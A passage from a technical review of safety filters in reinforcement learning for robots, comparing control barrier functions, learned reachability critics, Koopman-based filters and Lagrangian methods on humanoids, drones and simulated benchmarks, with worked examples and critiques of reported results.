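Other methods restrict actions more when the model's predictions are uncertain. RL-CBF subtracts the model's uncertainty from the margin. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats situations where its model is too uncertain as failures and trains the filter to avoid them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does the same for an agent that is still learning. As new data improve the model, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter permits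 more actions. In simulated cart-pole and walking tasks, this agent failed about a hundredth as often during training as established methods did.

Avoiding uncertainty works if the robot can choose where to go, but a push can put a walking robot into an unfamiliar state without warning. The filter then has to act on whatever estimate it has. Ju and colleagues do not report a test without the slack, so it is unclear whether the slack helps.

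### Noise, pushes and uneven ground

Ju and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO and with PPO plus a neural control barrier function, a learned barrier that checks one step at a time. Training varied the robot's physical properties, sensor noise and control delays at random. The tests then exposed the robot to two kinds of disturbance, each on flat and on uneven ground:

- Action noise added random errors to the policy's output, with a standard deviation of half the action range.
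- Pushes suddenly changed the velocities of the body and joints and the joint positions, by up to twice as much as in training.

Under action noise, plain PPO's success rate collapsed even when the noise was infrequent. Both filters kept it much higher, and the new method did best, especially with frequent noise. The noise resembles the output of a bad policy, so a filter may remove some of it before the robot moves, which plain PPO cannot do. Pushes reduced every method's success more gradually, but the methods ranked in the same order. The new method also kept more of the reward.

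Another version of the filter used a critic that took only the state as input, and predicted the next state with the simulator's standard equations. It did better under very frequent action noise but worse under pushes. In one run on uneven ground, it predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the actual next state scored close to 1, so the filter made unnecessary corrections.

Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with the fall predictor from *SafeFall* (2025), which switches a humanoid robot to a protective policy once a fall is unavoidable. On average, their critic warned 30 steps before a failure on flat ground, against 12 for SafeFall's predictor, and 25 steps against 17 on uneven ground. The critic also raised more false alarms. SafeFall needs less warning because it only has to soften the fall, and tests on a real, full-sized robot showed that it reduces damage.

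The accuracy figures in this comparison are harder to interpret. On flat ground, the paper reports that the critic misjudged 8% of unsafe episodes and 7% of safe ones. Those error rates would imply an accuracy above 90%, but the paper gives 62%.

Ju and colleagues tested their filter only in simulation, so the results do not show how well it would work with a real robot's sensors and motors. They also did not test a Lagrangian method, so it is unclear whether penalizing falls during training would have worked as well. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a real four-legged robot in cluttered surroundings. When this filter predicts a collision, it uses a full physics model to search for safer places to put the feet. It substantially reduced safety violations with little change to the intended movement, but it needs the physics model, which Ju and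 colleagues' main version does not.

### How far ahead to look

Ju and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. With H = 1 the filter missed falls that developed slowly, and the robot failed more often under strong disturbances. With H = 50, a full second, it became overcautious. It intervened more often, which lowered the reward and sometimes even the success rate. H = 25, or half a second, gave the most consistent results across the disturbances and both kinds of ground. (The paper's list of settings gives H = 5, but its text recommends 25.)

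A longer horizon makes the prediction harder because more can happen before the outcome is known. Two robots in the same state may meet different bumps over the next second, so one falls and the other does not. A critic trained on such cases gives intermediate scores to many states from which the robot could still recover easily.

The best horizon also depends on what the robot has to predict. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict the worst future safety reading. One-step updates pass information about a fall back only one step at a time, so their method draws a random number of steps for each example and uses the worst reading over those steps. They tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which had to keep its balance when pushed or avoid balls that people threw at it. The table shows what share of the time before a failure remained when the critic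 first gave a warning.

| Average look-ahead in training | Simulation, balance | Real robot, pushes | Real robot, balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 99.98% | 81% | 74% |
| 20 steps | 99.97% | 82% | 72% |
| 2 steps | 57% | 84% | 49% |
| 1 step | 26% | 74% | 41% |

In simulation, long look-aheads were far better than short ones. On the real robot, they were still better for balls, which fly smoothly and which a motion-capture system tracked precisely. For pushes, 2 steps did as well as 100, and the differences among the top three rows are smaller than the variation between runs. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that noisy body sensors make a real robot's movements harder to predict than simulated ones. A horizon chosen in simulation, such as Ju and colleagues' half second, may therefore be too long for a real robot.

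### When the nearest safe action is not the best one

A filter that predicts further ahead still chooses the action nearest to the policy's proposal from those that pass. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults in this rule and addresses them with a filter for robots with many joints.

One fault is that the nearest safe action may be bad for the task. If a robot walks straight towards a person, the smallest correction may be to stop, although turning would let it continue. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) had pointed out that projection can make a policy suboptimal if the policy was trained without it. Making the smallest correction at each step also does not necessarily minimise the total. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, added a learned prediction of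 future corrections to an ordinary barrier filter for a simulated drone. Steering slightly earlier roughly halved the drone's total correction cost over 100 test flights. The barrier condition remained a hard constraint, so safety did not depend on the prediction.

The rule's other fault is that when no action passes, the projection has no solution and the rule does not indicate which action would do the least harm. SQRL and Q-Barrier need a separate fallback rule for this case, whereas FAITH trains a single network to choose actions whether or not any action passes.

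Its critic Q(s, u) predicts the worst moment ahead, like the reachability critic of He and colleagues, but with the opposite sign, so a positive value means that a limit will be broken. A second network learns to turn each proposed action u₀ into a filtered action u that minimises

|u − u₀|² + w · max(0, Q(s, u) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin and w is a weight that grows during training. If the proposal passes, both terms are zero and the filter leaves it alone. If it fails but another action passes, a large w moves the result close to the nearest passing action. If nothing passes, the second term is positive everywhere and pulls the result towards the least harmful action.

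Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the policy proposes +1, and Q = 0.3 + 0.1u, so every action has some predicted harm. Setting the derivative 2(u − 1) + 0.1w to zero gives u = 1 − 0.05w. The filter picks 0.5 for w = 10 and 0 for w = 20. For w ≥ 40, it picks −1, the least harmful action. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact minimiser has at most D²/w more predicted harm than the best action, where D is the greatest distance between two actions.

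They address the first fault by training the task policy with the filter in place and rewarding it only for the task. The filter still searches for a nearby action, but the policy can learn to propose the turn itself, which the filter then leaves unchanged. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training through a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and no others, does not reduce long-run performance. FAITH's learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

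FAITH came close to the known optimum on a small test problem, where a point on a line had to stay within a limit while the reward drew it outside. It kept the point within the limit from every starting state where this was possible, with a return of −220.6 against the optimum of −219.4. When the policy trained without the filter, the return fell to −230.5 and 2.5% of runs broke the limit. On a Safety Gym task in which a car drives in a circle, FAITH was the only method without violations, in a comparison that included RCRL, a Lagrangian method that uses reachability values.

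Zhang and colleagues then simulated a G1 humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. In the walking task the robot followed speed commands, and in the push task it was also pushed at the start. A fall outside the region counted as safe. The table compares FAITH with a control barrier function that is based on a simplified model of the robot and is stricter for smaller α.

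| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Push: safe runs | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simplified barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simplified barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH matched the strictest barrier's safety and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The barrier with α = 1 had only about ten more unsafe runs out of 4,096. In the push task, FAITH's lead of 0.9 percentage points over the strictest barrier could be chance. Its return was lower because it gives up its balance and falls away from the protected region when it cannot both stay upright and keep clear. In runs where every method entered the region, FAITH's deepest intrusion averaged 0.153, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the barriers and 0.253 without a filter,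 though FAITH's depth varied widely between runs.

The weight w has to be large enough. When it was capped at a quarter of its normal maximum, the point on a line broke the limit in almost every run. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the humanoid policies on a real G1, which kept its balance after a light push and fell away from a row of boxes after a strong one. They did not measure safety rates in these demonstrations. The harm score measures only how far the robot enters the region, not how hard it would hit someone.

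## A humanoid robot: filtering in training, then removing the filter

The filters for walking robots described so far stay on after training, so the robot has to compute its margin at every step from noisy sensors. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a control barrier function only while training in simulation, then let a real Unitree G1 humanoid walk without it. They wanted the policy to learn to satisfy the barrier condition on its own. Wagener, Boots and Cheng had the same aim earlier in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, where they objected that most methods are either unsafe during training or need an external safety mechanism permanently.

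### A filter and a penalty

CBF-RL simplifies the robot to a point whose velocity v is the action. For obstacle avoidance, the point is the robot's position on the floor, and h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The barrier condition is then

∇h·v ≥ −αh,

where α is now a constant. This is a single linear constraint, so the projection formula from the cruise controller gives the filtered velocity directly. The shortcut saves a lot of time, because the simulator runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once and would otherwise have to solve an optimisation problem for each copy at every step.

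The second part of the method is an extra reward term that penalises proposals the filter has to correct:

min(0, ∇h·v + αh) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1.

Here v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered one, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The first part measures how far the proposal falls short of the barrier condition. The rest drops from 0 towards −1 as the filter's correction gets larger. A proposal that meets the condition receives no penalty.

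Suppose the gap is 0.2 metres, α = 1, and the policy proposes to walk straight at the obstacle at 0.8 m/s. The condition allows only 0.2 m/s, so the filter reduces the speed by 0.6 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the extra term is −0.6 + e^(−1.44) − 1 ≈ −1.36. In their navigation experiments, Yang and colleagues multiply this term by 100, so the proposal lowers the reward by 136 points, while a step towards the goal at full speed adds 20. The simulated robot never walks at 0.8 m/s, but the policy still learns that proposing that speed lowers the reward.

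### A continuous condition on discrete steps

The filter uses the continuous-time barrier condition, but the simulator moves in time steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues work out how much this mismatch can reduce safety.

1. During one step the robot moves by Δt·v. If h had no curvature, it would change by exactly Δt·∇h·v, which the filter keeps at or above −αΔt·h.
2. Curvature adds an error. Let μ be the largest error that can occur in one step.
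3. Together these give h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h(now) − μ.

This is the discrete barrier condition with η = αΔt and a constant slack μ. The bound therefore has the same form as the one for slack in RL-CBF:

h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k · h(start) − μ/(αΔt).

The last term disappears as the steps get shorter, because μ shrinks faster than Δt. Suppose the robot must stay inside a circle of radius 1 metre, h is 1 minus its squared distance from the centre, its top speed is 1 m/s and α = 1. The error in one step is at most (1·Δt)². With 0.1-second steps, h can fall to −0.1, which puts the robot about 5 centimetres outside the circle. With 0.01-second steps, the overshoot is at most 5 millimetres. If the robot must instead avoid a single round obstacle, the curvature helps, because a straight step always ends at least as far away as the linear estimate predicts.

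The theorem has several conditions:

- h is smooth.
- The action sets the velocity of the point directly.
- The filtered velocity satisfies the barrier condition everywhere and varies with position without jumps.
- The robot stays within a bounded region.
- αΔt is greater than 0 and at most 1.

The experiments do not meet all of them. In the navigation task, h is the smallest of the distances to several obstacles and walls, so it has a kink wherever the two nearest are equally close. A humanoid also can't change its velocity at will, since it first has to shift its weight or place a foot.

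### Navigation with and without each part

To separate the effects of the filter and the penalty, Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles on a flat plane. They then tested it in 1,000 random layouts and counted any collision as a failure.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
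| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty. The filter had steered it around obstacles during training, so it never collided with one and was not trained to avoid them itself. While the filter stayed on, the penalty made no measurable difference (99.0% against 98.8%).

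For a robot that will run without a filter, most of the benefit came from the penalty. Adding the filter in training raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 layouts. The difference was clearer when the simulator added random errors to the robot's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed: success was 91.7% with the penalty and filter, and 87.6% with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

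### Obstacles and stairs

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the G1 that control the twelve joints of its lower body 50 times per second. In the first test on the real robot, a depth camera located obstacles, the software approximated them as cylinders, and the operators gave velocity commands that directed the robot toward them. The robot changed its velocity and walked around the obstacles.

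On stairs, the toe of the moving foot can hit the next riser, the vertical face of a step, so h is the horizontal distance between the foot and that riser. A matrix called the Jacobian converts joint velocities into foot velocity, so the condition is again linear in the action. With α = 5, for example, a foot 10 centimetres from the riser may move forward at no more than 0.5 m/s.

The robot climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high and two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, but with a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on the risers and stumbled. Yang and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and give no success rates. The stair training also rewarded the robot for lifting its feet according to the height of the next step and penalised forces on the moving foot, so the barrier may not account for the whole difference.

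Stair climbing is the best argument for removing the filter after training. The closed-form filter needs very little computing power, but it requires the position of the next riser. The simulator provides this information, so the barrier can be used during training. The real robot climbed without any view of the stairs, relying on sensors in its own body, so a runtime filter could not have computed h.

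### What the robot loses with the filter

A working filter corrects a bad proposal whatever caused it. Without the filter, every policy network error reaches the motors, and the theorem about discrete steps no longer applies because it assumes filtered velocities. Even the navigation policy trained with both parts only tended strongly to act safely, and nothing checked its individual actions.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the same loss on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a figure-eight path. They used a model predictive safety filter, which accepts an action only if it can find a plan for the next 20 steps that ends in a region where a backup controller can keep the drone safe. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the path, so following the path perfectly would break the limits.

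The full method filters actions during training, penalises the squared size of each correction, and starts every episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. The table compares it with unfiltered training, both with and without a penalty for breaking the limits. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
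|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Unfiltered | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filtered | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filtered | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filtered | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 1, the policy had the highest return while the filter was on but could barely follow the path without it. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same either way, although it varied much more between tests without the filter. Return measures only how closely the drone follows the path. Without the filter, every policy broke the limits, though those trained with larger penalties did so less often.

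A policy also benefits from training with the filter it will use later. A policy trained without the filter keeps choosing actions that would break limits not enforced in training, and the filter's corrections make the flight jerky. Filtered training with a weight of 1 improved the return by 7% over unfiltered training without a penalty, but by only 2% over the best unfiltered version. It reduced the share of training steps outside the limits from at least 67% to about 0.2%. With a weight of 10, the filtered agent reached a return of 200 in a little over half as many steps as the fastest unfiltered one, though each step took about five times as long to compute.

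Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a more realistic simulation, then flew them on a small real drone with the filter on. The average return over five flights, out of a possible 375, was 264 for the policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for breaking the limits, 312 for the one trained with only the penalty, and 316 for the best one trained with the filter.

A designer can fade the filter out gradually instead of removing it all at once. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) tried this on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Near the obstacle, the robot carried out a weighted average of the policy's action and the filter's action, and the filter's weight fell to zero during training. The agent first learned to reach the goal and later learned to avoid the obstacle by itself. It also learned to drive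 out of the obstacle region after a collision and continue to the goal.

An agent trained with a permanent filter also reached the goal, but drove straight through the obstacle when the filter was off. Its critic had assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle. An agent that was penalised for deviating from the filter's action, but never corrected, learned neither task. A penalty alone had worked well for Yang and colleagues, probably because their robot was rewarded for all progress, whereas this one received a reward only on arrival. The drawback of fading out the filter is that the agent learns about collisions by having them, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

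### Many proposals, one executed action

An agent may rely on corrections partly because different proposals can have the same outcome once corrected. In the cruise-control example, the highest permitted acceleration was −1.1 m/s², so proposals of +1, 0 and −1 all lead to the same braking, next state and reward. The agent can't tell from experience that −1 is closer to being acceptable than +1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

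This matters most when the best action lies well inside the permitted range. Suppose braking at 2 m/s² would give the smoothest ride. Small changes to a proposal of +1 don't affect the ride, so the policy may never learn to brake at 2 m/s².

How the problem appears in the calculations depends on where the programmer puts the filter. If the programmer treats it as part of the environment, the critic scores proposals. An exact critic would give +1, 0 and −1 the same score, so its slope there would be zero. But a learned critic is inexact, and its network tends to smooth over the corner at −1.1, which can leave a slight slope that points the policy in the right direction.

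The other option is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and backpropagate through it, as Emam and colleagues did. For an action with several components, this removes the part of the gradient that points along g, at right angles to the edge of the permitted set. If g = (0, 1) and the critic's gradient is (0.4, 0.9), only (0.4, 0) passes through the filter. The remaining gradient can move the proposed action along the edge but not towards the inside. In a corner where two limits meet, no gradient remains for a two-component action. The filter removes these parts of the gradient exactly, however inaccurate the critic is.

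### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both arrangements. For some algorithms, such as A2C, training is also the same. A2C picks actions at random and learns only the values of states. It makes a proposed action more likely if the rewards that followed were higher than the critic's estimate. Those rewards and state values are the same in both arrangements, so from the same starting point both versions make identical updates. The proof does not cover PPO, which Yang and colleagues used for CBF-RL, although PPO also learns state values.

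The choice does matter for algorithms such as TD3, which picks a single action in each state and learns from the slope of a critic. Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the heating and electricity use of a building, with seven training runs for each. Results were similar on the pendulum, but on the other three tasks TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment, and several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

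When the filter is part of the environment, a penalty can restore the missing signal. The usual penalty subtracts w·|u − u_safe|² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the executed action and w is a weight. For a proposal of +1 and a limit of −1.1, the penalty is about 4.4w, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches the limit. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns which actions will lead to corrections later.

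When the filter is part of the policy, programmers usually add the same squared distance directly to the policy's training objective. This term accounts only for the current correction. It also has no further effect once the proposal reaches −1.1, so it can't move the policy on to −2. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic that predicts the total of all future corrections.

On every task, TD3 with the filter in the policy and one of these two remedies did at least as well as TD3 with the filter in the environment and a penalty. The second critic worked better for the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, where safe behaviour and good performance largely coincide. The direct penalty worked better for navigation, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles and the best action lies on the edge of the permitted set. These results use the best of four penalty weights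 for each method. Putting the filter in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, so the simpler method of filtering in the environment with a penalty is a sensible default.

CBF-RL follows that default. The simulated robot carries out the filtered velocity, while the algorithm learns from the policy's proposals, with a smaller penalty for those closer to acceptable. RL-CBF instead handled the problem by adding its past corrections to the next proposal.

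### Why a permissive filter costs no reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, mentioned in connection with FAITH, proves that a perfect filter does not prevent an agent from eventually performing as well as the best policy that never fails. This contradicts a common assumption that filters limit eventual performance, though a policy that accepts failures may well earn more reward.

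The proof starts from the largest set of states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in this set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, which doesn't have to be the nearest.

Suppose an agent can coast, brake or accelerate. Coasting is worth 4 in total future reward, braking is worth 3, and accelerating leads to a crash. The filter replaces accelerating with coasting.

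1. Without a filter, an agent restricted to safe actions chooses between 4 and 3, so its best value is 4.
2. With the filter, the agent may propose anything, and its three proposals are worth 4, 3 and 4. The best value is again 4.
3. This holds in every state, because the filter turns the full set of proposals into exactly the set of safe actions. The Bellman equations for the best values are therefore identical in the two cases.
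4. With a discount factor below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the best values are the same everywhere.

The example also shows why the filter needs to be permissive. If an overcautious filter replaced coasting with braking too, every proposal would be worth 3 and the agent would lose 1. Most barrier filters are overcautious in this sense. For a system without randomness, a barrier filter is perfect only if h describes the largest safe set and η = 1.

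The theorem does not justify removing the filter. In the example, accelerating and coasting have the same value for the filtered agent, so an optimal policy may propose either. If it proposes accelerating, the agent will crash as soon as the filter is removed. The proof requires the same filter in training and in use. It also assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter do not change over time, and that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy in the filtered environment. Equal optimal values don't guarantee this last condition, and action aliasing can make it harder to meet.

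The experiments used a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In one it had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other drive fast around a circle close to walls. Since nobody has a perfect filter for such a car, the researchers trained a fallback policy and a safety critic, and built two approximate filters from them. The first relied on the critic's score. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car came safely to a stop.

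With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on either task. With the critic alone, it had some, but fewer than with CPO or an unfiltered agent. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agent and CPO. On the circle task, the car learned faster with the simulating filter and reached a clearly higher return than with any other method, probably because it wasted less time hitting walls.

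These results agree with the theorem but don't test it directly, because the filters were not perfect. The violation counts also cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps spent training the task policy, not the two million spent training the fallback policy beforehand. A designer can reuse the same filter for other tasks with the same car and hazards without training the fallback policy again, but the simulating filter also needs a simulator that can run while the car is driving.

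## Koopman barrier filters: the two approaches on the same tasks

Most of the experiments so far compared a filter with an unprotected agent, or a Lagrangian method with its own variants. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a filtered agent and a Lagrangian agent on the same six simulated tasks. Their filter learns its model from data, so it needs less prior knowledge than the cruise controller's filter.

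### Making a nonlinear system linear

A quadratic program can correct an action quickly if the predicted barrier score is linear in that action. Robots are rarely linear, but extra coordinates can help. Suppose a system with two state variables x and y follows

x_next = 0.9x, y_next = 0.8y + x² + u,

where u is the action. The square makes the system nonlinear. If we treat w = x² as a third coordinate, then w_next = (0.9x)² = 0.81w and y_next = 0.8y + w + u. All three equations are now linear. This is the Koopman approach, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, and engineers call the step to more coordinates lifting.

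For most systems, no finite list of coordinates makes the equations exactly linear. Kushwaha and Biron keep the original state variables and add 32 bump-shaped functions, each of which is largest near one typical state. They record 10,000 transitions under random actions and fit two matrices, A and B, to them:

z_next = A·z + B·u + r.

Here z is the list of coordinates and r is the remaining error. The barrier must also be linear, with the form h = c·z + d. A limit on an original state variable already has this form. For example, if a cart's position p must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, the barriers are 0.2 − p and 0.2 + p.

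### A margin for model error

1. The true next score is h(next) = h(Az + Bu) + c·r, so the model error matters only through c·r.
2. Kushwaha and Biron measure |c·r| on 2,000 further transitions and choose ρ so that 95% of the measurements lie below it.
3. The filter requires h(Az + Bu) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now) + ρ.
4. Whenever |c·r| is at most ρ, the error cannot use up more than this extra margin, and h(next) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now).

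For CartPole, the error margin ρ is 0.0009 and η is 0.9. With the cart 5 centimetres from the limit, the predicted next score must be at least 0.005 + 0.0009 = 0.0059, so ρ adds less than a millimetre. This margin is the same in every state, whereas RL-CBF subtracts more in unfamiliar states.

The guarantee holds only if ρ covers the error at every step and the filter never needs slack. A 95% margin is far too small for the first condition. For ρ to cover the error for two barriers over 1,000 steps with 98% probability, the chance of a miss must be at most 0.001% per barrier per step. Kushwaha and Biron estimate that this would take roughly 100,000 measurements instead of 2,000. The measurements also come from random actions, while a trained policy visits different states. Kushwaha and Biron therefore treat ρ as a diagnostic, not proof of safety.

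### Results on six tasks

All the learning agents use SAC. The filtered agent's critic learns from the executed actions, and its policy also receives a penalty for proposing actions that fail the barrier condition. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation over three training runs, followed by the share of unsafe steps.

| Task | Barrier filter | Lagrangian | Fixed penalty | Plain SAC |
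|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, stabilisation | 88.6 ± 0.3; 0% | 34.0 ± 33.4; 20.4% | 54.4 ± 38.1; 21.8% | 88.5 ± 0.6; 23.0% |
| CartPole, tracking | 97.0 ± 1.5; 0% | 20.8 ± 18.1; 33.2% | 89.3 ± 0.5; 18.3% | 95.6 ± 0.5; 35.0% |
| Quadrotor, stabilisation | 195.5 ± 1.6; 0.4% | 196.3 ± 1.7; 0.5% | 195.3 ± 0.5; 0.3% | 196.0 ± 1.0; 0.6% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 170.6 ± 32.1; 0.4% | 194.3 ± 0.7; 1.5% | 192.7 ± 1.1; 0.7% | 195.8 ± 0.2; 12.5% |
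| Walker | 2,607 ± 202; 37.0% | 2,801 ± 9; 3.3% | 2,826 ± 200; 13.1% | 3,803 ± 292; 77.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,290 ± 22; 82.8% | 6,781 ± 1,022; 97.7% | 7,267 ± 756; 97.8% | 7,741 ± 550; 97.9% |

On CartPole, the filter removed every recorded violation without lowering the return. The Lagrangian agent's returns varied enormously between runs, which Kushwaha and Biron attribute to an oscillating multiplier. The agent was also hardly safer than plain SAC. They do not report its cost budget or the multiplier's step size, so better settings might have changed this result.

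CartPole suits the filter because the cart's position is one of the model's coordinates, so the barrier is exact and only the position forecast can be wrong. But the barrier ignores speed, like the bare track limits in the first section. Suppose the cart is 1 centimetre from the limit and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s, and the policy acts every 0.02 seconds. Coasting fails the check only when the cart is this close, and passing would then take a deceleration of about 9.5 m/s², almost the acceleration of gravity. A filter that reacts this late cannot do much, so the policy probably learned to keep away from the limits. By the end of training on the tracking task, the filter changed only about 0.02% of actions. Early in training, the lowest score in an episode was negative, and it took up to 20,000 steps to rise above zero.

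The quadrotor has to stay above a minimum altitude. Thrust affects altitude only through vertical acceleration, so Kushwaha and Biron use a weighted sum of the remaining altitude and the vertical speed as the score, much like Xiao and Belta's second score ψ for cars. This raises the action's influence on the score, |g|, from 0.000055 to 0.0022.

Even |g| = 0.0022 is small given the filter's slack setting. The program minimises ½|u − u₀|² + 10,000ξ², where ξ is the slack. Without motor limits, the corrected action covers a fraction |g|²/(|g|² + 0.00005) of any shortfall, which is about 9% for this |g|, and slack covers the rest. On the tracking task, the filtered agent had the fewest unsafe steps, but its return fell and varied widely, which Kushwaha and Biron link to slack during aggressive manoeuvres. The fixed penalty left 0.7% of steps unsafe and kept almost all of the return.

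Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a speed limit. The linear model predicts the abrupt impact of their feet on the ground badly, so ρ rises to 0.70 for Walker and 1.78 for HalfCheetah. If Walker's score is 0.5, the next score must be at least 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75. The robot must therefore slow down even though it is within the limit. If its motors cannot slow it enough in one step, the filter uses slack.

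Kushwaha and Biron also argue that the filter switches off when the robot is far too fast, because the right-hand side of the condition becomes negative and any action passes. This seems wrong. At h = −8 the right-hand side is about −0.1, so an action would pass only if it raised the score by almost 8 in a single step. Slack is the more likely explanation here too.

On Walker, the Lagrangian agent was much safer than the filtered one and had a slightly higher return. A stricter filter did not help. With η = 0.7, it overrode 85% of actions and the return collapsed to 26. With η = 0.5, slack was so common that 84.5% of steps were unsafe. Each of these settings had only one training run. After 150,000 steps, all the settings had looked safe because the robot had not yet learned to run fast.

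### Two safety scores that disagree

Kushwaha and Biron also report each agent's cost per episode, and these figures change the comparison.

| Task | Filter: unsafe steps | Filter: cost | Plain SAC: unsafe steps | Plain SAC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, stabilisation | 0% | 9.6 | 23.0% | 9.6 |
| CartPole, tracking | 0% | 23.9 | 35.0% | 28.4 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.4% | 32.3 | 12.5% | 31.4 |
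| Walker | 37.0% | 66 | 77.8% | 778 |
| HalfCheetah | 82.8% | 191 | 97.9% | 979 |

Plain SAC's cost on HalfCheetah, 979 in 1,000 steps, matches its 97.9% of unsafe steps. The filtered agent's cost does not match its percentage of unsafe steps. On CartPole stabilisation it has no unsafe steps but the same cost as plain SAC, and on HalfCheetah its cost is far lower than expected from its percentage of unsafe steps.

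The paper counts a step as unsafe when h is negative, so the filter's barriers may have used different limits or units from the benchmark's cost. The reported minimum of h on CartPole stabilisation also suggests this, because it is 1.94, and with limits of ±0.2 metres the smaller of the two scores can never exceed 0.2.

The filter made no difference to cost on CartPole stabilisation but cut it by 80% on HalfCheetah, a reduction no other method came close to. On Walker, its cost was twice the Lagrangian agent's (66 against 33) but half the fixed-penalty agent's. The zero-violation result therefore needs to be repeated with violations counted the same way for every agent.

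### Evidence from other comparisons

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods, with five training runs each. The tasks were a cart-pole, blood glucose control with insulin, a quadrotor flying to a goal and a four-legged robot on uneven ground. The table gives average return and the number of violations.

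| Method | CartPole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 479; 74 | −155; 24 | 0.6; 2,437 | 602; 1,896 |
| Barrier filter | 448; 44 | −143; 13 | 132; 877 | 13; 17,502 |
| Lagrangian | 475; 99 | −193; 24 | 0; 262,756 | 18; 17,825 |
| Simplex | 385; 0 | −124; 0 | 18; 50 | 1,881; 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 478; 0 | −131; 0 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |

The barrier filter had fewer violations than the Lagrangian method on the first three tasks, and both failed on the quadruped. On the quadrotor, the spread in the barrier filter's return was almost as large as the average (132 ± 123). The Lagrangian agent earned nothing there and had a hundred times as many violations as plain SAC, which suggests bad settings or failed training.

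The barrier filter was not at its best either, because it used the limits themselves as barriers, such as those on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Like the altitude limit, both have relative degree two, so when the condition fails, no action can repair it. Cao and colleagues report that the quadratic program often had no solution near the boundary and acknowledge that more tuning might help.

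Simplex and AutoSafe had better information. Both use a safe controller and a matching safe set, which Cao and colleagues computed in advance from a linear model that includes speeds. Simplex hands over to this controller at a threshold. AutoSafe, their own method, executes (1 − w) times the policy's action plus w times the safe one. With m as the margin, scaled from 0 at the boundary to 1 well inside, the weight is

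w = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1),

where the agent learns p. Halfway to the boundary, w is 0.38 for p = 1 but only 0.007 for p = 10. The blending also shrinks the policy's random exploration as danger approaches.

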